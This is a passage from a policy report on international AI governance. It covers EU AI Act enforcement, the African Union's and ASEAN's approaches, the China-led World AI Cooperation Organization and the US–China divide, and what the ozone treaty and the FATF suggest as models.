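The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the law therefore doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's position would be easier to defend if the companies were already selling the same models in the EU, because it would be hard to assess a model on the market properly without considering how it behaved in the laboratory. The lawyers have the better argument if nobody outside the company could use the model. The Act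 would then have much the same gap as the Council of Europe's treaty, at the stage when outsiders know least about a model.

Capacity is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, The Future Society and others point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (summarized by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The omnibus lets officials enter business premises to inspect AI applications, but only within the EU, so they could not search a data centre in Texas.

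### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. It aims to use AI for development, build the necessary skills and infrastructure, reduce AI's risks, attract investment and increase cooperation. The strategy gives far more attention to farming, health care and education than to frontier models. In the first phase, planned for 2025 and 2026, governments were to write national strategies, set up institutions and raise money.

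The African Union's strategy is not legally binding on member states and provides no money. The Union has long depended on outside donors for much of its programme budget, so its priorities compete with theirs. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments declared their support for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and charitable money. That target is nearly twice the planned value of the EU's gigafactories, but the declaration did not oblige anyone to pay.

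Member states have made more visible progress on plans than on laws. Mauritius published a national AI strategy in 2018, Egypt in 2021, Rwanda in 2023 and Kenya in 2025. Three of these four came before the continental strategy, so they cannot be credited to it. The continental strategy may have been most useful to governments that had not yet started. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, is setting up an Africa AI Council to coordinate the work.

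Africa has one binding regional text that covers some AI. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention, protects people from significant decisions based solely on the automated processing of their data. It could apply to a bank in a member country that let software alone reject loan applications. But the convention took from 2014 to 2023 to get the 15 ratifications it needed, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. A new African AI treaty could take as long. A protocol or guidance on how data protection authorities should apply the existing rule to AI would probably be quicker.

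### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and shows companies how to apply them. For instance, to decide how closely people should supervise a system, a company considers how likely and how severe any harm would be. Software that recommends products in an online shop could run without a person approving each recommendation, while a system that helps to diagnose disease should leave the decision to a doctor.

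An expanded guide for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, followed in January 2025. It covers nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and labels that show where content came from. Both guides draw heavily on frameworks that Singapore had written for its own companies.

Voluntary guidance is the natural choice for ASEAN. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule. They also traditionally avoid interfering in one another's affairs, and they have no regional body like the European Commission to enforce such a rule. Their resources also differ greatly. Singapore's income per person is dozens of times that of Laos, and a law that Singapore could apply within a year might be too much for a small ministry elsewhere to administer. Several governments are competing for data centres and technology investment and do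 not want to deter companies.

Some ASEAN members are nonetheless moving toward binding laws of their own. Vietnam's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and gives those already in use a year or more to comply. Malaysia's government began preparing an AI bill in 2025. Singapore has kept its general frameworks voluntary but passed a narrow law in 2024 against deepfakes of election candidates. ASEAN's guides may help keep the new laws compatible, because legislators in each country can start from the same principles, but they could still attach different duties to a shared word such as "fairness".

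### Local fit and comparison

Regional rules can reflect needs that a global treaty would overlook. For example, faulty machine translation into Tigrinya is a serious problem for a clinic in northern Ethiopia but hardly a concern for the AI Office. An African strategy can give local languages and farming the priority they deserve.

Countries within a region differ widely, however. The African Union includes both Egypt and the Seychelles, and ASEAN includes both Singapore and Myanmar, so national governments have to do much of the adaptation. Adapting rules to "local conditions" can also mean serving the interests of local companies. When France and Germany asked for a higher compute threshold, they were fitting the rules to European developers, even though the level of risk had not changed.

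Supporters also hope that governments will learn from the differences between regions. Governments have little to compare at present, because Europe's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply and ASEAN does not require companies to report whether they follow its guides. Even with good data, a lower rate of harm in Europe than in Africa could have many causes besides the law.

Smaller comparisons would be more useful. Vietnam and Singapore could both record how often people complain about automated loan decisions, before and after Vietnam's companies have to comply. The two economies are very different, but the change in each country would be informative. The governments would have to agree on what to count, and an observatory could help with that.

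### How far the EU's market spreads its rules

The Brussels Effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, depends on whether a company can cheaply make a separate version of its product for each market. For frontier models, that depends on the rule. A developer trains a model once, so it is likely to use the same security measures, documentation and safety tests everywhere, but it can easily limit a label or a complaints procedure to European users.

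Companies can also avoid a region's rules by not offering their products there. Meta's 2024 licence for its models that could process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. If enough developers did the same, European users would lose access to new models, and people elsewhere would gain no protection from the EU's rules. So far, most developers have chosen to comply because the EU's market is so large.

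EU officials do not seem to think market size is enough. According to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections of November 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international.

Regional rules can also place different demands on the same company. Usually the company can meet them all by paying for extra paperwork, but one authority can demand what another forbids. For example, if the EU's AI Office asked a developer for all its evaluation results, US secrecy rules could prevent the developer from handing over those from classified American tests. Neither the EU nor the United States could resolve that conflict alone.

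### Rules without a vote

If developers do follow EU rules everywhere, billions of people will live under a law that their governments had no part in writing. Kenya and Indonesia, unlike the European Parliament and the Council, cannot block a new compute threshold, even if it affects every model their citizens use. A Kenyan start-up that wants to sell a hiring tool in Europe will also have to meet the high-risk rules, with far less money for lawyers than its European competitors have.

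The usual reply, that these countries get free safety testing they could not otherwise afford, is right for some dangers. A model that is harder to steal or less likely to help someone build a weapon is safer for everyone. But the Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU's own market, and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic included whether the breaches had hit organizations in the EU. A developer could satisfy the AI Office with a model whose safeguards worked badly in Kiswahili or Vietnamese. The joint tests by the safety institutes found such weaknesses, and no European official has a duty to fix them.

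Other governments could use the EU's findings without copying its law. When the AI Office decides that an AI application has broken the rules, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty. A regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta could then ask the company to make the same correction locally. The regulator would have to gather any further evidence itself, because the omnibus allows the AI Office to use evidence from such investigations only for the purposes of the Act.

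## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the US–China split

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China is setting up in Shanghai. Indonesia, which has no vote on the EU's AI rules, is a founding member. The United States did not sign and is building its own partnerships. A layered architecture can include many institutions, but connecting them is harder when the two leading AI powers support different ones.

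### What the agreement creates

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) presents the plan as a response to developing countries that want to narrow the digital divide. According to China Daily's *每日一词* (2025), the Chinese government also wanted a platform that matches supply with demand. Because China is a major supplier of AI, the platform could bring it customers as well as allies.

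*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the agreement, under which WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and global governance, and try to keep the development of AI beneficial, safe and fair. The summary doesn't quote any of the agreement's articles, and it omits the rules on voting and funding and the number of ratifications needed for entry into force. The voting rules are the most important omission because they will determine whether smaller members such as Laos can outvote China.

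The RCC is a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several of its neighbours. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source development. None of these involves inspecting developers or limiting what they build.

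There is more evidence of funding in China's promises than in descriptions of the agreement. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026), President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77 shared them equally, each would get about seven a year. Xi also promised cooperation centres with regional blocs, including ASEAN and the African Union, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. These commitments are China's own, and it could carry them out without WAICO.

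WAICO is outside the UN system. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the organization some recognition but no UN mandate. WAICO's work may overlap with the UN's. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for building AI skills and capacity.

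Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) records that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. The Council of Europe's treaty took 20 months to receive its first ratification. But China, as the host, had reasons to hurry, and joining an organization usually requires fewer changes to domestic law than accepting human rights obligations.

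Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). This suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. WAICO was still at the planning stage that month. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman on moving ahead with preparations and making the organization operational.

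### Who belongs to what

Twelve of the first 29 signatories were Asian countries and ten were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The others included Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia in Europe. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

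| Membership | Countries |
|---|---|
| WAICO and the Council of Europe treaty | Georgia |
| Council of Europe treaty and the safety-institute network | Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Safety-institute network, but no separate signature on the treaty | Australia, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| WAICO, but no signature on the treaty | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Russia, Serbia, Vietnam and others |

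Official announcements and press reports of the signings name 24 of WAICO's members, none of which belongs to the safety-institute network. Georgia is the only one of the 24 that has signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but this small overlap is weaker evidence of a split than it looks, because only Georgia and Serbia have been eligible to sign. The others cannot join until the treaty enters into force and its members invite them.

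Kazakhstan is a better test of whether a country can work with both powers, and neither appears to have made it choose between them. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, also went to Washington and signed a US-led statement on AI growth, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. He then signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia.

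### What the United States supports

The US government has opposed new global institutions for AI while building looser groups around its own technology. In February 2026, the US strongly objected when the UN General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel (LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China used the same meeting to present its cheap, open-source models as a public good (TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

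In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the American alternatives. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, and its founding declaration is nonbinding. The United States and 34 other countries supported the AI Opportunity Partnership, a joint statement from the same summit in favour of economic growth through AI. Neither sets safety rules for developers. A US executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, but expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

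President Donald Trump's statements in November 2026 varied more. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

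The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary tests and narrow security measures. An agreement that limited both countries equally would meet the condition about China, whereas a domestic law that limited only American companies might not. Trump's stated objection to guardrails is therefore weaker against a deal with China than against regulation by the United States alone, though this does not mean that he wants such a deal.

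More than 1,100 employees of AI companies want the government to go further. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, they asked it to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter is good evidence of concern inside the industry, but employees cannot commit their companies to anything.

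The letter asks for the means to slow down, which is less than asking for an immediate pause. Governments could, for example, develop methods for checking one another's data centres before agreeing on when to use those methods. But this is not a stated task of either WAICO or Pax Silica, so it would need another forum or direct talks between the United States and China.

### Playing one power off against the other

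WAICO and the American groups impose no known limits on developers, so countries so far have few strict rules to escape through forum shopping, the usual worry about rival institutions. A country that joins both is mostly seeking technology, training and investment.

That gives smaller countries some bargaining power, and having two suppliers leaves them less exposed to a sudden decision by either. Tanner and colleagues report on a July meeting of officials and experts where speakers discussed the US government's hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Several companies were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive.

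The same competition could weaken safety rules later. A supplier that required customers to monitor dangerous uses might lose business to one that did not. This is most likely to happen through technical standards, since harmonizing them is one of WAICO's reported functions, and participants at the July meeting thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

WAICO could approve an easy test for agents, and its members could agree to accept the results. A company whose agent often leaked passwords might then fail a test based on the safety institutes' methods, pass WAICO's, and sell the agent in 38 countries. A member that wanted a stricter test would risk losing the company's investment to a neighbour. The problem would be much smaller if both groups used the same test and differed only on the passing score, because buyers could then compare the results.

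Several participants also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. A proposal for common incident reports could then fail because of who made it. Villalobos and Maas had warned of a similar split between two rival treaties, one led by the United States and one by China. WAICO partly resembles the Chinese-led treaty in its emphasis on sharing benefits, but the United States and its allies have not written the safety treaty that was supposed to rival it.

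### Countries that other bodies left out

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily, defends WAICO on the grounds that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly underrepresented in it. The claim about underrepresentation is well supported, since the UN's scientific panel found that 118 countries take no active part in the major discussions. Fragmentation is an odd reason to found another organization, because a new one could add to it.

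Most of WAICO's members had no part in writing the Council of Europe's treaty, but they can help shape WAICO from the beginning. Ethiopia's government called its membership a sign of commitment to international cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice is more open about national interest in *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). It expects membership to speed up the adoption of new technology and support Uzbekistan's aim of becoming a regional leader in AI.

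Independent evidence also suggests that governments want what China is offering. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before its Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An institution that begins with training and access will therefore appeal more to many ministries than one that begins with testing frontier models, which their countries do not build.

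Critics at the July meeting said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. But ten African countries were among the first signatories, and at least three more joined within weeks, bringing the total to about a quarter of the continent's countries. The criticism about commitments is stronger. Participants thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises, and countries can download those models without joining any organization.

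Some WAICO members already took part in other major international forums. Brazil and Indonesia belong to the G20, and France involved Brazil in the discussions at the 2026 G7 summit. WAICO will do most for inclusion if countries such as Togo and Laos get a real say in its standards, which depends on its voting rules and on who pays for its staff.

### Which functions need both powers

Several parts of a layered architecture can work even if the United States and China don't belong to the same institution. Either country can train officials in Ethiopia, and Ethiopia benefits whether or not the other does the same. The EU can enforce its law against American and Chinese companies that sell in its market. Human rights treaties protect people in the countries that apply them, even if other countries stay out.

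Scientific assessment depends more on information from the United States and China than on their approval. The UN's panel has two American members despite the US objection to it. Ideas also spread between the two countries without a common organization. The International AI Safety Report groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects, and participants at the July meeting noted that the same categories appear in Chinese AI law.

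Testing belongs partly in this group. Institutes can publish methods for anyone to use, but shared methods do not give a foreign tester access to a private model. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organizations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. Connecting that initiative to the safety-institute network would be worthwhile even if China never joined the network.

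The United States and China could cooperate in an emergency without agreeing about regulation in general. Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, and an American institute finds that a simple change turns it into a powerful hacking tool. Nobody could recall the copies already downloaded, but the company could stop distributing the model, and both governments could warn the operators of hospitals and power grids. That would take a contact who answers quickly and an agreement on what to share. Participants named incidents with open-weight models among the subjects on which the UN could make little progress without US–China cooperation.

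A lasting limit on frontier development depends most on the United States and China. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a treaty among all the other countries would cover only 10%. American rules alone could slow most of today's frontier development. But if American developers stopped and Chinese ones continued, China would have 60% of the remaining computing power, and political pressure to end the pause would grow.

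The two governments would not need to join each other's institutions to agree on such a limit. In July 2026 they were preparing their first official talks on AI under Trump, according to TNW. President Joe Biden and Xi set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed no new organization to do this, but they created no way to check whether either side was keeping its word.

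## Older systems that combine the same parts: ozone and money laundering

The United States and China belong to two older systems that combine many of the parts proposed for AI governance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a binding treaty to protect the ozone layer, with expert panels and a fund for poorer countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on common standards, regional bodies and peer review instead of a treaty. Both have operated for more than 35 years, so there is much better evidence about their results than about any AI institution's.

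### How expert panels feed into ozone decisions

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of these and other listed chemicals each country may produce and consume. Its members must reassess the limits at least every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment, and the panels report within a year of being convened.

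There are three panels. One studies the ozone layer, and another studies how its loss affects health and the environment. The third judges whether industry can do without a chemical, and at what cost. Many of its experts come from industry and know whether a replacement works in a factory.

Hundreds of experts write and review the scientific assessment, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). NOAA's schedule for the 2026 edition set a January deadline for second drafts, an outside review in April, and a July meeting in Geneva to settle the executive summary. The full report is due at the end of December.

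The panels cannot change a limit, but unlike the UN's AI panel, they report to a meeting of governments that can. AI governance also has no equivalent of the third panel. An AI version would judge whether developers could get the same benefits from a safer kind of system and what the change would cost. Engineers from companies and safety institutes could staff it now, because governments would not have to agree on any limits first.

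### Adjustments and amendments

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten an existing limit through an "adjustment", which works as follows:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
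3. The UN, which keeps the official record of the treaty, notifies every member of the decision.
4. Six months later the new limit binds all members, including any that voted against it.

For example, members adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*, the changes to three of the treaty's lists of chemicals took effect for all members on 5 August 1996. No parliament had to ratify them, because each country had accepted the procedure when it joined. A government cannot opt out of an adjustment, though it can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

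Adjustments made the limits on CFCs much stricter. The original wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, required countries to cut consumption to 80% of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. After the adjustments, richer countries had to reach 25% in 1994 and zero in 1996, except for uses the members agreed were essential.

An adjustment can only change the rules for chemicals already on the list. To add a new group of chemicals, the members have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. A government that agreed to end CFCs faster can therefore still decline to restrict a different industry.

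The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how much slower this is. It covers the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that members negotiated for seven years before adopting it, and it took effect in January 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it, so 23 still had no obligation to cut HFCs. Even so, world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

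An AI treaty could use the same division. Members could lower a compute threshold or strengthen a security standard by adjustment, and use an amendment to regulate something new. But the ozone limits have a scientific basis that AI lacks. The treaty gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage it does with that of the same mass of CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnage by this number:

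calculated level = tonnes × ozone-depleting potential

One hundred tonnes of halon-1301, a fire-fighting gas with an ozone-depleting potential of 10, count as 1,000, while 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a refrigerant with a potential of 0.055, count as 5.5. Training compute is also a single number, but no known factor converts FLOPs into danger. A model trained on genetic data and a general chatbot could use the same amount of compute and pose very different risks.

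The voting rule would be contentious too. Under the 1987 rule, the countries supporting an adjustment had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. If an AI treaty counted computing power in the same way, the United States would have a veto, because it has most of that power. The present double majority would give no single country a veto. A government might accept having no veto over rules on refrigerants but would be far more reluctant to accept this for a technology its armed forces rely on.

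### The fund for poorer countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year got ten more years to comply with the early limits. Since the early 1990s the Multilateral Fund has also paid their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. For instance, if a refrigerator factory had to buy new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund could pay for the conversion but not for an unrelated expansion.

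Richer members pay into the fund based on the UN's scale of contributions, and a committee balanced between richer and poorer members supervises the spending. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

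The treaty ties the duties of poorer countries to this money. If a developing country cannot comply because the funding is inadequate, it can notify the secretariat, and the other members cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it while they consider the case. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to create the fund. The timing is good evidence that money mattered to the two largest developing countries, though they also faced trade limits if they stayed out.

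An AI fund could pay for things with a clear price, such as training inspectors or testing models in Kiswahili. Compensation for a country that gave up a frontier model would be much harder to calculate, because nobody knows what the model would have earned. Growing use of CFCs in poorer countries could have undone the cuts elsewhere, whereas most countries that would qualify for an AI fund do not build frontier models. The fund might persuade them to join a treaty and help them protect their own people, but it would do little to slow the leading developers.

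### Limits on trade with non-members

From 1990 members of the ozone treaty had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries outside it, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries. Members later extended the bans to other chemicals and to imports of some products containing them. A country that stayed out could therefore lose both customers and suppliers. The treaty allowed an exception for an outsider that met all the limits and supplied data to prove it, which made it hard to call the bans simple protectionism.

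These bans worked because the largest producers had already joined the treaty. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries or regional organizations, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A similar rule based on computing power would keep an AI treaty from taking effect without the United States, but not without China, whose share is much smaller. The drafters would need another condition to make sure that both joined.

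Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to the banned chemicals. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, and Belfield's proposal to deny them to countries without certified regulation depends on this. But a developer can send a model abroad over the internet, and anyone who has its weights can easily copy them. A ban would also push countries that make their own chips to make more. China could do that far more easily than most countries could have built a CFC industry for a shrinking market.

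Substitutes made both the bans and the limits easier to accept. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, could expect to sell the replacements. An AI developer can offer a smaller or more specialized model for many tasks, but it has no substitute to sell to a customer who wants the most capable model. A pause in frontier development would therefore cost the developer more than the end of CFCs cost DuPont.

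### What the ozone treaty achieved and what it missed

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances high above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Weather affects the size of the hole, so a single year's size is a poor guide to recovery. In 2026, weather increased the ozone loss without changing the long-term trend, according to NOAA (2026).

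The largest known gap in the treaty is an exemption that lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, which they convert into other products such as plastics. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) explains that negotiators thought only 0.5% of feedstocks would escape and that production would decline. Instead, reported use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that continued emissions at this rate could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

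Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, calls feedstock chemicals "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery*. The exemption for them was reasonable when negotiators wrote it. An AI treaty that exempted research inside companies could go wrong in the same way, since it would rest on a guess about how much research companies do and how much of it gets out.

Scientists can also check what governments report by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although all countries should have stopped making it by 2010. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI has no such independent record. Electricity use and chip sales can suggest that someone is training a large model, but they reveal little about what the model can do.

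The ozone system still needs upkeep. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members asked for more analysis and encouraged voluntary data sharing, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

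### How the FATF applies pressure without a treaty

The FATF has 40 recommendations, which no country is legally bound to follow. It recommends, for example, that governments make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and find out who really owns a company. The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries or territories and two regional organizations. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to their own members, and the whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

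Officials from other countries review each government in turn. They check whether its laws match the recommendations and, separately, whether the laws work in practice. To judge how well the laws work, they may look at how many launderers the courts have convicted and how much criminal money the police have recovered. The reviewers publish their report, and the government has to report back on the weaknesses they found.

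The FATF first gives a country with serious weaknesses time to correct them. If the country makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree on an action plan with its government. It puts the most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and calls on other countries to take measures against them.

Grey-listing is not a formal sanction, and most of its force comes from banks. Suppose an importer in a listed country wants to pay a German supplier. A foreign bank handling the payment may ask for more documents, charge more or decide that business with that country is no longer worth the risk. The importer then has a reason to complain to its government. South Africa was on the list from February 2023 to October 2025 while it completed its plan.

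### Better laws, uncertain results and real costs

Countries change their laws under this pressure. The FATF found in its 2022 review that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted countries.

The evidence that these laws reduce crime is much weaker. The same FATF review found that many countries still applied their laws poorly. A government can pass a law to get off a list and then do little to enforce it. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. That estimate is too old to judge the improvements since 2012, and any estimate of hidden money is uncertain.

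Listing can be expensive. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. Using international payment records, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, although the number they sent did not change. Other research has found no clear effect on bank flows. Countries with weak controls often have other problems that deter investors, so the effect of the list is difficult to isolate.

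Some of the harm falls on people who have not laundered money. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and of companies that migrants use to send money home, and some governments have used rules against terrorist financing to restrict groups that criticize them. The FATF revised its recommendation on non-profit organizations in 2023 to discourage such misuse. In 2024 it also decided to focus its listing process on richer countries and larger financial systems, and to give the poorest countries more time.

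Peer review would transfer well to AI. Governments could examine one another's AI regulators, and the African Union and ASEAN could organize reviews in their own regions. Reviewers would first need standards specific enough to grade a country against, and the safety institutes' eight practices are too general for that. They would also have to test whether a regulator could detect and stop a dangerous model, or countries would score well for laws they rarely enforced.

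A public list like the FATF's would work less well for AI. Banks respond to the FATF because they need access to the main financial centres, and regulators there can fine them. The nearest equivalents in AI are cloud companies and chip suppliers, which might refuse customers in a listed country. That would put pressure on countries that import AI, but it would have the least effect on the countries that build the most dangerous models. The FATF also usually decides by consensus, and under that rule the United States and China would be unlikely to agree to their own listing.

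### Do treaties usually work?

The ozone treaty may be a poor guide to treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure how well treaties work. The study's leader writes on the Democracy Without Borders website that the team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

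Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Of the design choices open to negotiators, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve results in these fields. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, also advise policymakers to use enforcement mechanisms. The successful treaties appeared to work mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, and less through long legal processes.

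These findings are discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which concerns human rights and has no penalties. They are more encouraging for designs that enforce rules through market access, as the Montreal Protocol did. The FATF is not a treaty, so the findings do not cover it directly, but its peer reviews and lists combine social pressure with consequences for ignoring it, the two things that seemed to help.

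The synthesis has important limits. Even if each of its 224 studies had examined a different treaty, they would have covered less than 0.1% of the more than 250,000 that exist. Governments also choose which treaties to join. A country that already protects its prisoners may sign a treaty against torture without changing anything, and a simple comparison of members and non-members would then make the treaty look more effective than it was. A treaty can also look less effective than it was if governments wrote it for a problem that was already getting worse.

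The Montreal Protocol's success also makes it hard to study, because every country has joined and researchers have no non-members to compare with members today. The synthesis therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work merely because many countries signed it, but it cannot be used to predict how a particular design would perform.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in military importance than refrigerants or bank accounts are. The table compares the conditions each system faced with those for frontier AI.

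| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Money laundering | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Production, trade and gases in the air | Laws and convictions, but not most hidden money | Uranium, plutonium and facilities | Chips and training compute, but not danger directly |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses | Lawful banking continues | Other energy sources, but no equal deterrent | Smaller models for many tasks |
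| Who has to change | A limited number of chemical makers and many users | Thousands of banks and other firms | Mostly governments | A few developers, mostly private |
| Military value | Low | Low | Very high | High |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works and finds widespread doubt about copying the IAEA. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and inspectors can count nuclear material far more easily than they can monitor software that changes quickly. Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

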